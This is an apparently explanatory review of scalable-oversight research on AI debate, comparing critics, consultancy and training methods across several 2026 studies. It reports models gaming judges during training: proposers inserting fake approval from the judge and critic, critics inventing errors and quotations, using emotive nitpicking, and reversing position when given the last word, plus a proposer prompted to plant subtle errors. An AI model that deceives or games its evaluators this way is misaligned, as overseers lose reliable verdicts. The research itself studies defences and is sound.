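Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic read the answer, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. Compared with consultancy, debate improved macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It made no detectable difference in the other two, although the experiment could have missed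 gains of up to about three to five points.

The earlier reductions of 7.3 to 10 points in wrongly accepted answers are measured as shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much less often the judge accepted a wrong answer in debate. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the larger Qwen3.5-122B on programming, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate. Only about 26% of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from roughly 61% to 33%. The same calculation gives a fall from about 49% to 22% for the Gemini pairing and from 70% to 47% for the Claude Opus pairing, both on puzzles.

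One-sided explanations also helped judges, but only by making them reject fewer right answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer to a puzzle, it rejected a right answer in 21.0% of its verdicts and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. A consultant's explanation cut false rejections to 2.5%, because it showed the judge how a right answer worked, but raised false acceptances to 27.7%. Adding a critic reduced false rejections to 0.8% and false acceptances to 18.5%.

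### The critic's first message

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and compared four versions of the transcript. The table gives macro-F1 for each, with the debater named before the judge.

| Task and models | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
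| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

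In the three pairings that benefited on puzzles and code, essentially all the improvement came from the critic's first message. The judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. This agrees with the finding from one-turn debates, although here the critic's first message is a response to the proposer's answer.

The mathematics results show why consultancy alone can be a misleading baseline. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by more than six points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone. Debate looked helpful only because the consultant's speeches had made the judge less accurate. Mathematics is also a less reliable test, because Elasky and colleagues could check only final answers. In pilot debates, they found a correct answer that depended on a step nobody had verified.

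A second speaker is useful only if it argues against the answer. Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second consultant on the programming problems. The two consultants each wrote and defended their own answer, whereas the double consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment defended opposite answers. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference to the stronger Qwen judge and lowered the weaker one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

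### When a critic's view is worth having

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was clearly better at this than a judge who saw only the answer. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. Every debater model was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

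One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. For three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the proposer's program accepted a sum of 3. Without a critic, the judge checked the supplied examples and approved the program. When there was a critic, the judge followed up its point about the minimum, wrote its own test and rejected the program.

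On another problem, a critic told the gpt-oss judge that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table that falsely listed a special rule for zero in the program, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a sample of correct verdicts, this judge checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude Opus classified the transcripts and no human checked a sample of its labels.

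Even the judges that benefited may have depended heavily on the critic's opinion. In their online account, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap probably arises because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably often accepting the view of a better classifier without scrutinising it. If so, the critic helped more by giving the judge a second opinion than by letting it weigh two cases, and the judge's accuracy would depend on the critic remaining honest.

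A stronger judge gained less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model used for the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. The advantage of debate therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3. When the stronger judge was also given a simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt alone halved the original advantage, because elaborate instructions to be sceptical had made that judge worse in consultancy.

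The condition about the critic's ability rests on only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. The critic and judge also came from the same model family each time, so they may have shared blind spots.

### Whether this was debate at all

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the discussion of Elasky and colleagues' results. One was that macro-F1 can give a higher score to a judge that accepts about half the answers than to one that accepts nearly all of them, even if both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a weakness and calculated balanced accuracy, which gives guessing the same score whatever the acceptance rate. The choice of measure doesn't explain the result, because debate still improved balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings on puzzles and code, and by about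 1 point or less in the other two.

The other objection was that the protocol was closer to a grader with extra scaffolding than to adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer and both could win, whereas scalable oversight researchers need to know what happens when the models have opposed interests. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the protocol fit this description. They had chosen it to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy, and planned to train models under both kinds of reward.

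The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could win by agreeing, so they had little reason to invent faults and seldom did. They objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of their decisions on puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming. The study trained neither role, so its results measure how much a critic helps before it has been optimised to win.

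## Does an opponent stop a model from exploiting the judge?

A third explanation of debate's advantage is that training with an opponent changes what the proposer learns, and that this matters more than the opponent's help with any single verdict. When no opponent is present, a proposer can learn tricks that persuade the judge to approve wrong answers. If an opponent is also trained, and is rewarded for exposing these tricks, they may stop working. The proposer then has to give better answers to increase its reward.

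Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 on average. A bluff that the judge accepts 85% of the time earns 0.85, so training makes bluffs more common. Suppose that with a critic, the judge accepts 80% of right answers, 15% of ordinary wrong answers and 40% of bluffs. An honest attempt then earns 0.54 and a bluff earns 0.40, so training favours honesty.

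This critic persuades the judge to reject some right answers, but it still works because it hurts bluffs more than honest attempts. A critic that halved every acceptance rate would leave the bluff ahead, at 0.425 to the honest attempt's 0.33.

In a post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add a safeguard. The critic is one such safeguard, which they compare to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

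### A test on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the experiments in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and used the other half for validation. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

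The same model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. It reasoned in private before writing the text that the judge and the other player could see. Three of the experiment's set-ups used a judge. The fourth rewarded correct answers directly, which gave an approximate ceiling.

| Set-up | What determines the reward | Share of training spent on solutions |
|---|---|---|
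| Proposer only | Judge reads the solution | All |
| With critic | Judge reads the solution and a critique | About half |
| With critic and rebuttal | Judge reads the solution, a critique and the proposer's reply | About a third |
| Known answers | Program compares the final answer with the correct one | All |

The shares differ because each problem trains only one turn. The training procedure picks that turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and completes the debate from each one.

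The proposer's reward is again *r*, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. A rebuttal earns the same reward *r* as the solution. Averaging eight votes reduces the noise. If the judge would favour an answer 75% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of eight independent votes.

Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Going over it reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. Solutions had no word limit.

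### Accuracy with and without a critic

In proposer-only training, the reward kept rising while the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the MCC) steadily fell. Answer accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked later, about 40% of the way through training, and then stayed roughly level.

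Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% with proposer-only training, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% with training on known answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 percentage points of the 4.7-point gap between proposer-only training and training on known answers, or about 45%.

That percentage is quite uncertain. It combines three proposer-only runs with four debate runs that used different word limits and prompts, and the ceiling comes from a single run. If debate's peak were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the percentage would be only 23%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

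Kenton and colleagues also chose each run's peak using the same validation results they reported. A run that stays on a plateau has more chances to record a lucky high score than one that peaks and declines, so this choice may slightly favour debate. They put more weight on lasting accuracy than on the higher peak, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop a run.

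### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, declaring the solution sound. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the proposer's writing.

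In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day in numerical order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come first. The right answer is 704, since the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might type others before it arrives. After its solution, the proposer wrote made-up approval from both the critic and the judge. The real judge then repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it.

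Proposers trained with a critic didn't show the same behaviour late in training, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. This is the most direct evidence that an opponent can restrain the proposer.

The critic's development was less encouraging, because it often conceded early in training that a solution was right but rarely did so late in training. Some of its objections were useful. In one debate, the proposer based its answer to a minimisation problem on a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the answer.

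Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These sometimes won the critic a vote or two but rarely a majority. In another debate, the critic attacked how a correct solution handled a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often the judge got such disputes right.

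A win rate can stay stable while strategies change, so Kenton and colleagues matched the proposer and critic against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies.

Gains in the judge-based rewards also carried over to new problems better than gains in the reward for known answers, with a much smaller gap between training and validation reward. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model exploited the judge sooner in proposer-only training. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that learns a trick on a few problems could use it on many others.

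### Was the pressure equal?

For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep training stable with two roles. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The same number of steps therefore put much less optimisation pressure on the proposer in debate than in proposer-only training.

If the proposer's movement at each step is proportional to the learning rate and to its share of the batch, a debate step moves it an eighth as far as a proposer-only step. Over equal numbers of steps, the end of debate training would then correspond roughly to a point 12.5% of the way through proposer-only training. Many training algorithms rescale their updates, which could cancel the effect of the smaller share but not of the lower learning rate, and would put that point at 25%. Both points are earlier than the 30% mark at which impersonation had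 become common in proposer-only training. The critic might therefore have had little to do with the lack of exploits in debate, because exploits might have needed more training to appear.

A matched control would test this directly, but the study and its appendices report no proposer-only run with the lower learning rate or with half the batch. They also don't report each model's KL divergence from its starting point.

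Results can differ depending on whether runs are compared by steps or by KL divergence. In an early stage of Wang's experiments, the effect of the model's size on judge exploitation depended on which measure was used. In a later result, a 3-billion-parameter judge lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge by both measures. The smaller judge reached that point after about 17 steps (5.0 to 7.3 nats) with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the larger judge after about 45 steps (13.5 to 15.8 nats) with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Comparisons of debate with proposer-only training also need to be checked by both measures.

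Debate's higher peak in judge accuracy is evidence that slower training doesn't fully explain how it differs from proposer-only training. If debate only slowed training down, accuracy would follow the same curve over more steps and peak at about 72.6%, as it did in proposer-only training. Instead it reached 74.7%. Matches between earlier and later versions also support this, since the debate proposer seemed to stop getting better at winning after 40% of training, while the reward in proposer-only training kept rising.

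But the higher peak doesn't prove the critic restrained the proposer. A lower learning rate might produce a better model even without a critic. Because the two roles share the same weights, practice at finding errors in solutions may also have made the model better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suspect the peak was higher because the judge stayed reliable for longer, which let the model keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion. They say they don't know the exact mechanism.

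### Restraint without an opponent

Changes to the training method can also prevent exploitation and improve the final model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. The smaller model still learned to exploit the judge, and its true performance collapsed.

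The collapse coincided with a rise in the size of the *gradient*, which measures how sharply the average reward changes when the model's weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They reasoned that a small change to an answer should rarely change its true quality very much, so a steep rise in reward often indicates a mistake by the judge. With the penalty, the judge remained reliable and true performance ended up higher than without it, although the model had no opponent.

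A lower learning rate is a different change, so this doesn't explain the debate result. Ackermann and colleagues note that a KL penalty, which also slows training, may not improve performance at all. Their experiment shows that a higher peak can come from the way training proceeds. They haven't shown that their own penalty prevents a model from settling on a trick that works reliably across many slightly different answers, as impersonating the judge might.

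Another alternative is to give the evaluator a few known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward also kept rising late in training while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This isn't possible where no answers are known, but many tasks include some answers that an expert can check.

A better judge may also be enough to prevent a collapse for a while. In Wang's experiments, neither model lost accuracy over 150 steps against the 7-billion-parameter judge, even without a critic. The judge still became easier to fool, accepting about half of the wrong answers by the end, up from roughly a fifth at the start. Across Wang's 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be exploited less, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect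 of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and model.

### Alternatives that didn't work

Kenton and colleagues tried four other ways to protect the judge. One was to show it two solutions by the same model and reward whichever it preferred. The judge could compare the solutions, but the model wasn't rewarded for using one to expose the other's faults. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in proposer-only training with the same number of judgements, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This suggests that comparison alone doesn't stop a model from exploiting the judge. However, both solutions could be wrong or use the same tricks, unlike in experiments where one of the two answers is always right.

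Kenton and colleagues also had the proposer write in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They think the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

The other two were versions of debate, one that could end in a draw and one against a frozen critic. In preliminary runs, neither did better than proposer-only training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. That fits the restraint explanation, since a frozen critic can't learn to expose new tricks. But they give few details of these runs and omit the learning rate, so the results don't show whether the trained critic or the slower training made the difference.

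### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words so that it could do little to solve a problem on its own. Without an opponent, the proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in both the judge's MCC and answer accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both a critic and a rebuttal, answer accuracy with the weakened judge was nearly the same as with the standard judge and a critic alone. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, which already held up well without one.

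The rebuttal result has the same problem of unequal pressure. Adding a third turn reduces the share of training spent on solutions from a half to a third, which could itself delay exploitation. But the advantage is also consistent with rebuttals helping a judge that can't check a misleading critic's claims.

With the weakened judge, the critics mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. They put claims in bold or capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Proposers used similar tactics in their rebuttals and accused the critic of dishonesty. Yet in its short assessments, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to examine a step in a correct solution. The proposer explained why the step was standard, and the judge accepted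 the answer.

In these runs, the critic often restrained the proposer without identifying real mistakes. The first example in this section shows how that could work. Invented objections still favour honest answers if they convince the judge less often when the solution is sound than when it is a bluff. They do harm if the judge believes them regardless of the solution's quality.

### When the instructions conflict with the reward

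Kenton and colleagues also prompted the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem in private, then introducing a subtle error that made the final answer wrong. At first its accuracy was much lower than usual, and it sometimes revealed this instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved problems as well as a normal proposer, probably because that was the easier way to win.

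This recovery happened with and without a critic, so the opponent can't have caused it. Debate still gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge. Without a critic, a deceptive proposer exploited the weakened judge more slowly than a normal one did. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions, and by then its reward was already high.

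The critic's instructions mattered just as little. In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and raise only important errors. In another version, it was instructed to make the strongest case against the solution and never call it correct. Critics with either prompt became equally adversarial and prone to nitpicking, because both received more reward whenever the judge rejected an answer.

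With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told both players to mislead. They told the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. The critic often invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed it, so the judge's verdicts were worse than in normal debate, but peak answer accuracy was about the same. They consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during training might not stop so easily.

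### A critic rewarded for the truth

An opponent might restrain the proposer better if it were rewarded for helping the judge reach the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with the correct answers. They trained one critic to say whether each solution was right. It did this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could be a useful critic.

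Another critic, trained to make the frozen judge reach the correct verdict by supporting right solutions and opposing wrong ones, improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or may have too rarely changed its initial verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that recognising a wrong solution is easier than persuading this judge that it is wrong.

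How much an opponent can help depends on the judge. A model stops being rewarded for a trick only if the judge believes the critic who exposes it. If the judge can't recognise a good objection, the critic learns to use whatever objection the judge finds convincing.

### Limits on the critic

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's tendency to favour longer text. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Answer accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly every solution, right answers get hardly more reward than wrong ones, so the proposer has almost nothing to learn from.

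Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's advantage to the order of the turns. The critic reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. This is desirable up to a point, because it forces the proposer to write very convincing solutions, but critics can also use the advantage against correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In their main experiments, a limit of up to 150 words was enough to keep accuracy stable. The critic was more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated, but training reached similar peaks under the different limits.

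The result therefore depends on the word limits. An opponent with no word limit stops the proposer from exploiting the judge but exploits the judge itself. Word limits reduce that risk, but they also make it harder for the opponent to explain a subtle error. Even if developers didn't know the correct answers, they could notice an opponent that wins nearly every debate. They would find it much harder to notice that a word limit had kept the opponent from explaining a real mistake.

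## What happens when the critic is optimised

The critic is also a model under optimisation pressure. Training could make it better at finding real errors, or only better at convincing the judge that errors exist. Elasky and colleagues found that judges already seem to rely heavily on untrained critics, so the second possibility is serious.

### Training the critic on mathematics problems

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic together with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-30B for both roles. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B itself in another. Kenton and colleagues describe this work as concurrent with their own.

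The researchers tried two lengths of debate. In the shorter one, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. The longer one adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, they also trained one proposer by consultancy, which they expected to do worst, and another on the known answers, which they expected to do best.

Answer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ranked between consultancy and training on known answers, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the Qwen judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, the four methods' results were hard to distinguish.

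The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, fell. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, it dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it was. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then declare the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

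Wells and colleagues are cautious about the gain in answer accuracy. They used one random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They also didn't do a run with an untrained critic, so they can't say whether training the critic contributed to the gain.

Kenton and colleagues are also concerned that part of the improvement may be Qwen3-30B learning to work within a token limit. Wells and colleagues limited each piece of its output, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because the model could already solve most MATH problems. Learning to work within the limit wouldn't explain why debate beat consultancy, though, unless the limit affected the two differently.

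### Why the answers could still improve

The proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers, because training compares its attempts with each other. Wells and colleagues generated eight debates for each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each individual reward. Suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, and that a share *s* of the eight attempts are right. On average, a right answer then scores above the group's mean by

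*a* − [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*] = (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*).

The average push towards right answers depends only on the gap between the acceptance rates *a* and *b*. If a harsh critic lowers them from 90% and 50% to 50% and 10%, the gap is still 40 points, so the push is unchanged.

This breaks down when the critic wins too often. Suppose it reduces the acceptance rates to 10% for right answers and 2% for wrong ones. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, there is then a 61% chance that a judge voting once per answer will reject all eight, compared with 4% at acceptance rates of 50% and 10%. When all eight are rejected, every attempt gets the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from the problem. This may explain why accuracy kept rising for Wells and colleagues, if their critic misled the judge often but not nearly always, and collapsed when Kenton and colleagues trained critics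 without a word limit, if those critics almost always won.

### The advantage of speaking last

Wells and colleagues say the critic behaved this way because it always had the last word in their debates and nothing rewarded it for being honest.

Speaking last can help in two ways. The judge may give more weight to what it read most recently, or the last speaker may make a claim that nobody gets to answer. Evidence for the first effect is mixed. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 tended to favour the side that spoke last. Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) favoured the side that spoke first. In debates where the experimenters had not deliberately introduced bias, these judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, although this comparison rests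 on only 72 judgements.

The critic's late change of position is an example of the second effect, which doesn't depend on a judge's preference for one position in the transcript. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, which would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the proposer's last defence. The critic could still save a new accusation for its final statement, so the judge would also have to disregard points first raised there.

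Elasky and colleagues had debaters write their rebuttals at the same time but always showed the judge the critic's rebuttal last, so reading order could still have biased the verdicts. Judging each debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts would reduce any such bias.

### Making unfounded criticism costly

The other remedy Wells and colleagues propose is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. But it is hard to decide when the proposer has shown this. A proposer rewarded for doing so would call every criticism spurious, and a judge that believed the critic's invented errors might also believe the proposer's invented defences.

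Elasky and colleagues plan to test a reward that gives the critic a reason to concede. When the two models disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains anything, except that both lose if both are wrong. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the judge believes an objection to a correct answer with probability *f*, that objection earns the critic

*f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1

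on average. Conceding earns 0, so a bluff pays only if it works more than half the time. When the critic's reward is simply the share of votes against the proposer, a bluff pays whenever it wins any extra votes. The weakness of the new scheme is that two models can agree on a wrong answer, and someone has to discover this before the penalty can apply.

A penalty for unfounded criticism has worked in a related setting. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended on the format of the verifier's response and on how close its score was to an expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the right score and making up the flaws.

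Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

format × closeness to the expert's score × quality of the criticism.

Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct score supported entirely by invented flaws can receive no reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both rewarded and measured this improvement, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than criticising better.

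The method suits weak judges in one respect because, according to Shao and colleagues, checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But mathematicians had to grade the proofs used to train the first verifier and then grade that verifier's criticism. Unlike a critic in a debate, the verifier also gained nothing from making a proof look bad. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also describes training a proof verifier with a reward for the quality of its criticism, but its reviewing model compares the reported errors with experts' annotations instead of grading the proof again.

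Word limits are a cruder remedy, because a short critique can still be emotive and false. A limit of 768 tokens (several hundred words) did not prevent bluffing in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

### Checking the critic's claims externally

A developer can also use an external validator instead of a judge to settle the dispute. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic named one specific thing that it expected to be wrong with an answer, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program would fail. The validator then checked that claim by comparing the statement with Wikipedia or testing the program on that input. If the critic was right, it received a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer received 0. Otherwise the rewards were reversed.

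Harsh language doesn't help this critic, because no judge reads it. With a perfect validator, every claim against a correct answer fails the check, so the only mistakes in the reward are false acceptances, which happen when the critic overlooks an error in a wrong answer. A better critic makes these mistakes rarer.

On eight-sentence biographies, training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its share of correct statements from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every statement reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. On programming, the average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 for one model and from 50.8 to 53.2 for another.

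The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model ended up slightly less accurate than before training (60.7% against 61.9%). The method is also limited to flaws that the critic can state as a checkable claim, such as a program's failure on a given input. That probably excludes flaws like a poor choice of research question.

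The validator in effect supplies the truth about one small point, so these results don't show how a weak judge would perform, but they support the original proposal's idea of narrowing a dispute to a single point.

### Selecting critiques instead of training the critic

Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs optimising at all by using best-of-N to vary the pressure on each role separately. For every question, it sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The full set took about 52,500 outputs and cost about $500 per question. The judge answered yes or no to whether the proposed answer was correct, and the score was its relative probability of saying yes.

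The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate. In an invented example, one question has three answers, and each answer has two critiques.

| Answer | Score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Average over critiques | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

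An unoptimised critic picks either critique with equal probability, so each answer's score is the average of the two. A best-of-2 critic draws twice, with replacement, and keeps the critique more damaging to the proposer. It therefore uses the more damaging of the two critiques three quarters of the time, so B scores ¾ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.80, or about 0.43.

The proposer then uses these scores to select an answer. Under best-of-4, it chooses the top-ranked answer 80% of the time, the second 19% and the third 1%. Without a critic, B ranks first, so selection lowers answer accuracy from 33% to 19%. With an unoptimised critic, A ranks first and accuracy rises to 80%. Optimising the critic lowers every score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so accuracy stays at 80%.

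Optimising the critic can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the two critiques leave A at 0.95 and 0.35, where the second is a convincing false objection, and leave B at 0.60 and 0.50. The averages are the same as before, but with the best-of-2 critic A now scores 0.50 and B scores 0.53. B ranks first again and accuracy falls back to 19%. A stronger critic therefore helps only if the most damaging critiques lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

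### Results on programs, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the proposer and critic and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. The tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to be proved in the formal language Lean.

Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, it lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy, reducing the overoptimisation that occurred when the proposer faced the judge alone. Optimising the critic made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F, where the proposer's win rate rose. The rebuttal gave the proposer the last word, which seems to have helped wrong answers win on miniF2F.

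A debate also involves more text than a single answer, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer had no opponent but could think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F, the extra thinking helped more than debate, perhaps because a formal proof needs a long chain of reasoning that a critic can't supply afterwards.

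These results cover only 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench. To leave room for improvement, Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved at least once but in no more than 60% of eight attempts. The general pattern was the same on another 30 questions, picked at random from those the model sometimes but not always solved. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from optimising the critic, because mild selection hardly changes the ranking of the answers and strong selection makes the result depend on a handful of critiques. On LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal, the optimised critic looked slightly better, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the improvement was real.

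The average also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually because it produced a numerical counterexample. It did harm on another problem, where the program was wrong but even the strongest critique gave no input that broke it, only two that the program handled correctly.

One of the successful critiques shows how little the judge may have checked. The problem asked how many steps a random walk on a tree takes, on average, to visit every node. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a tree with a centre and two leaves, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and so found no error, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. The judge's estimate fell to zero after a stronger critique gave 4 and rejected the formula.

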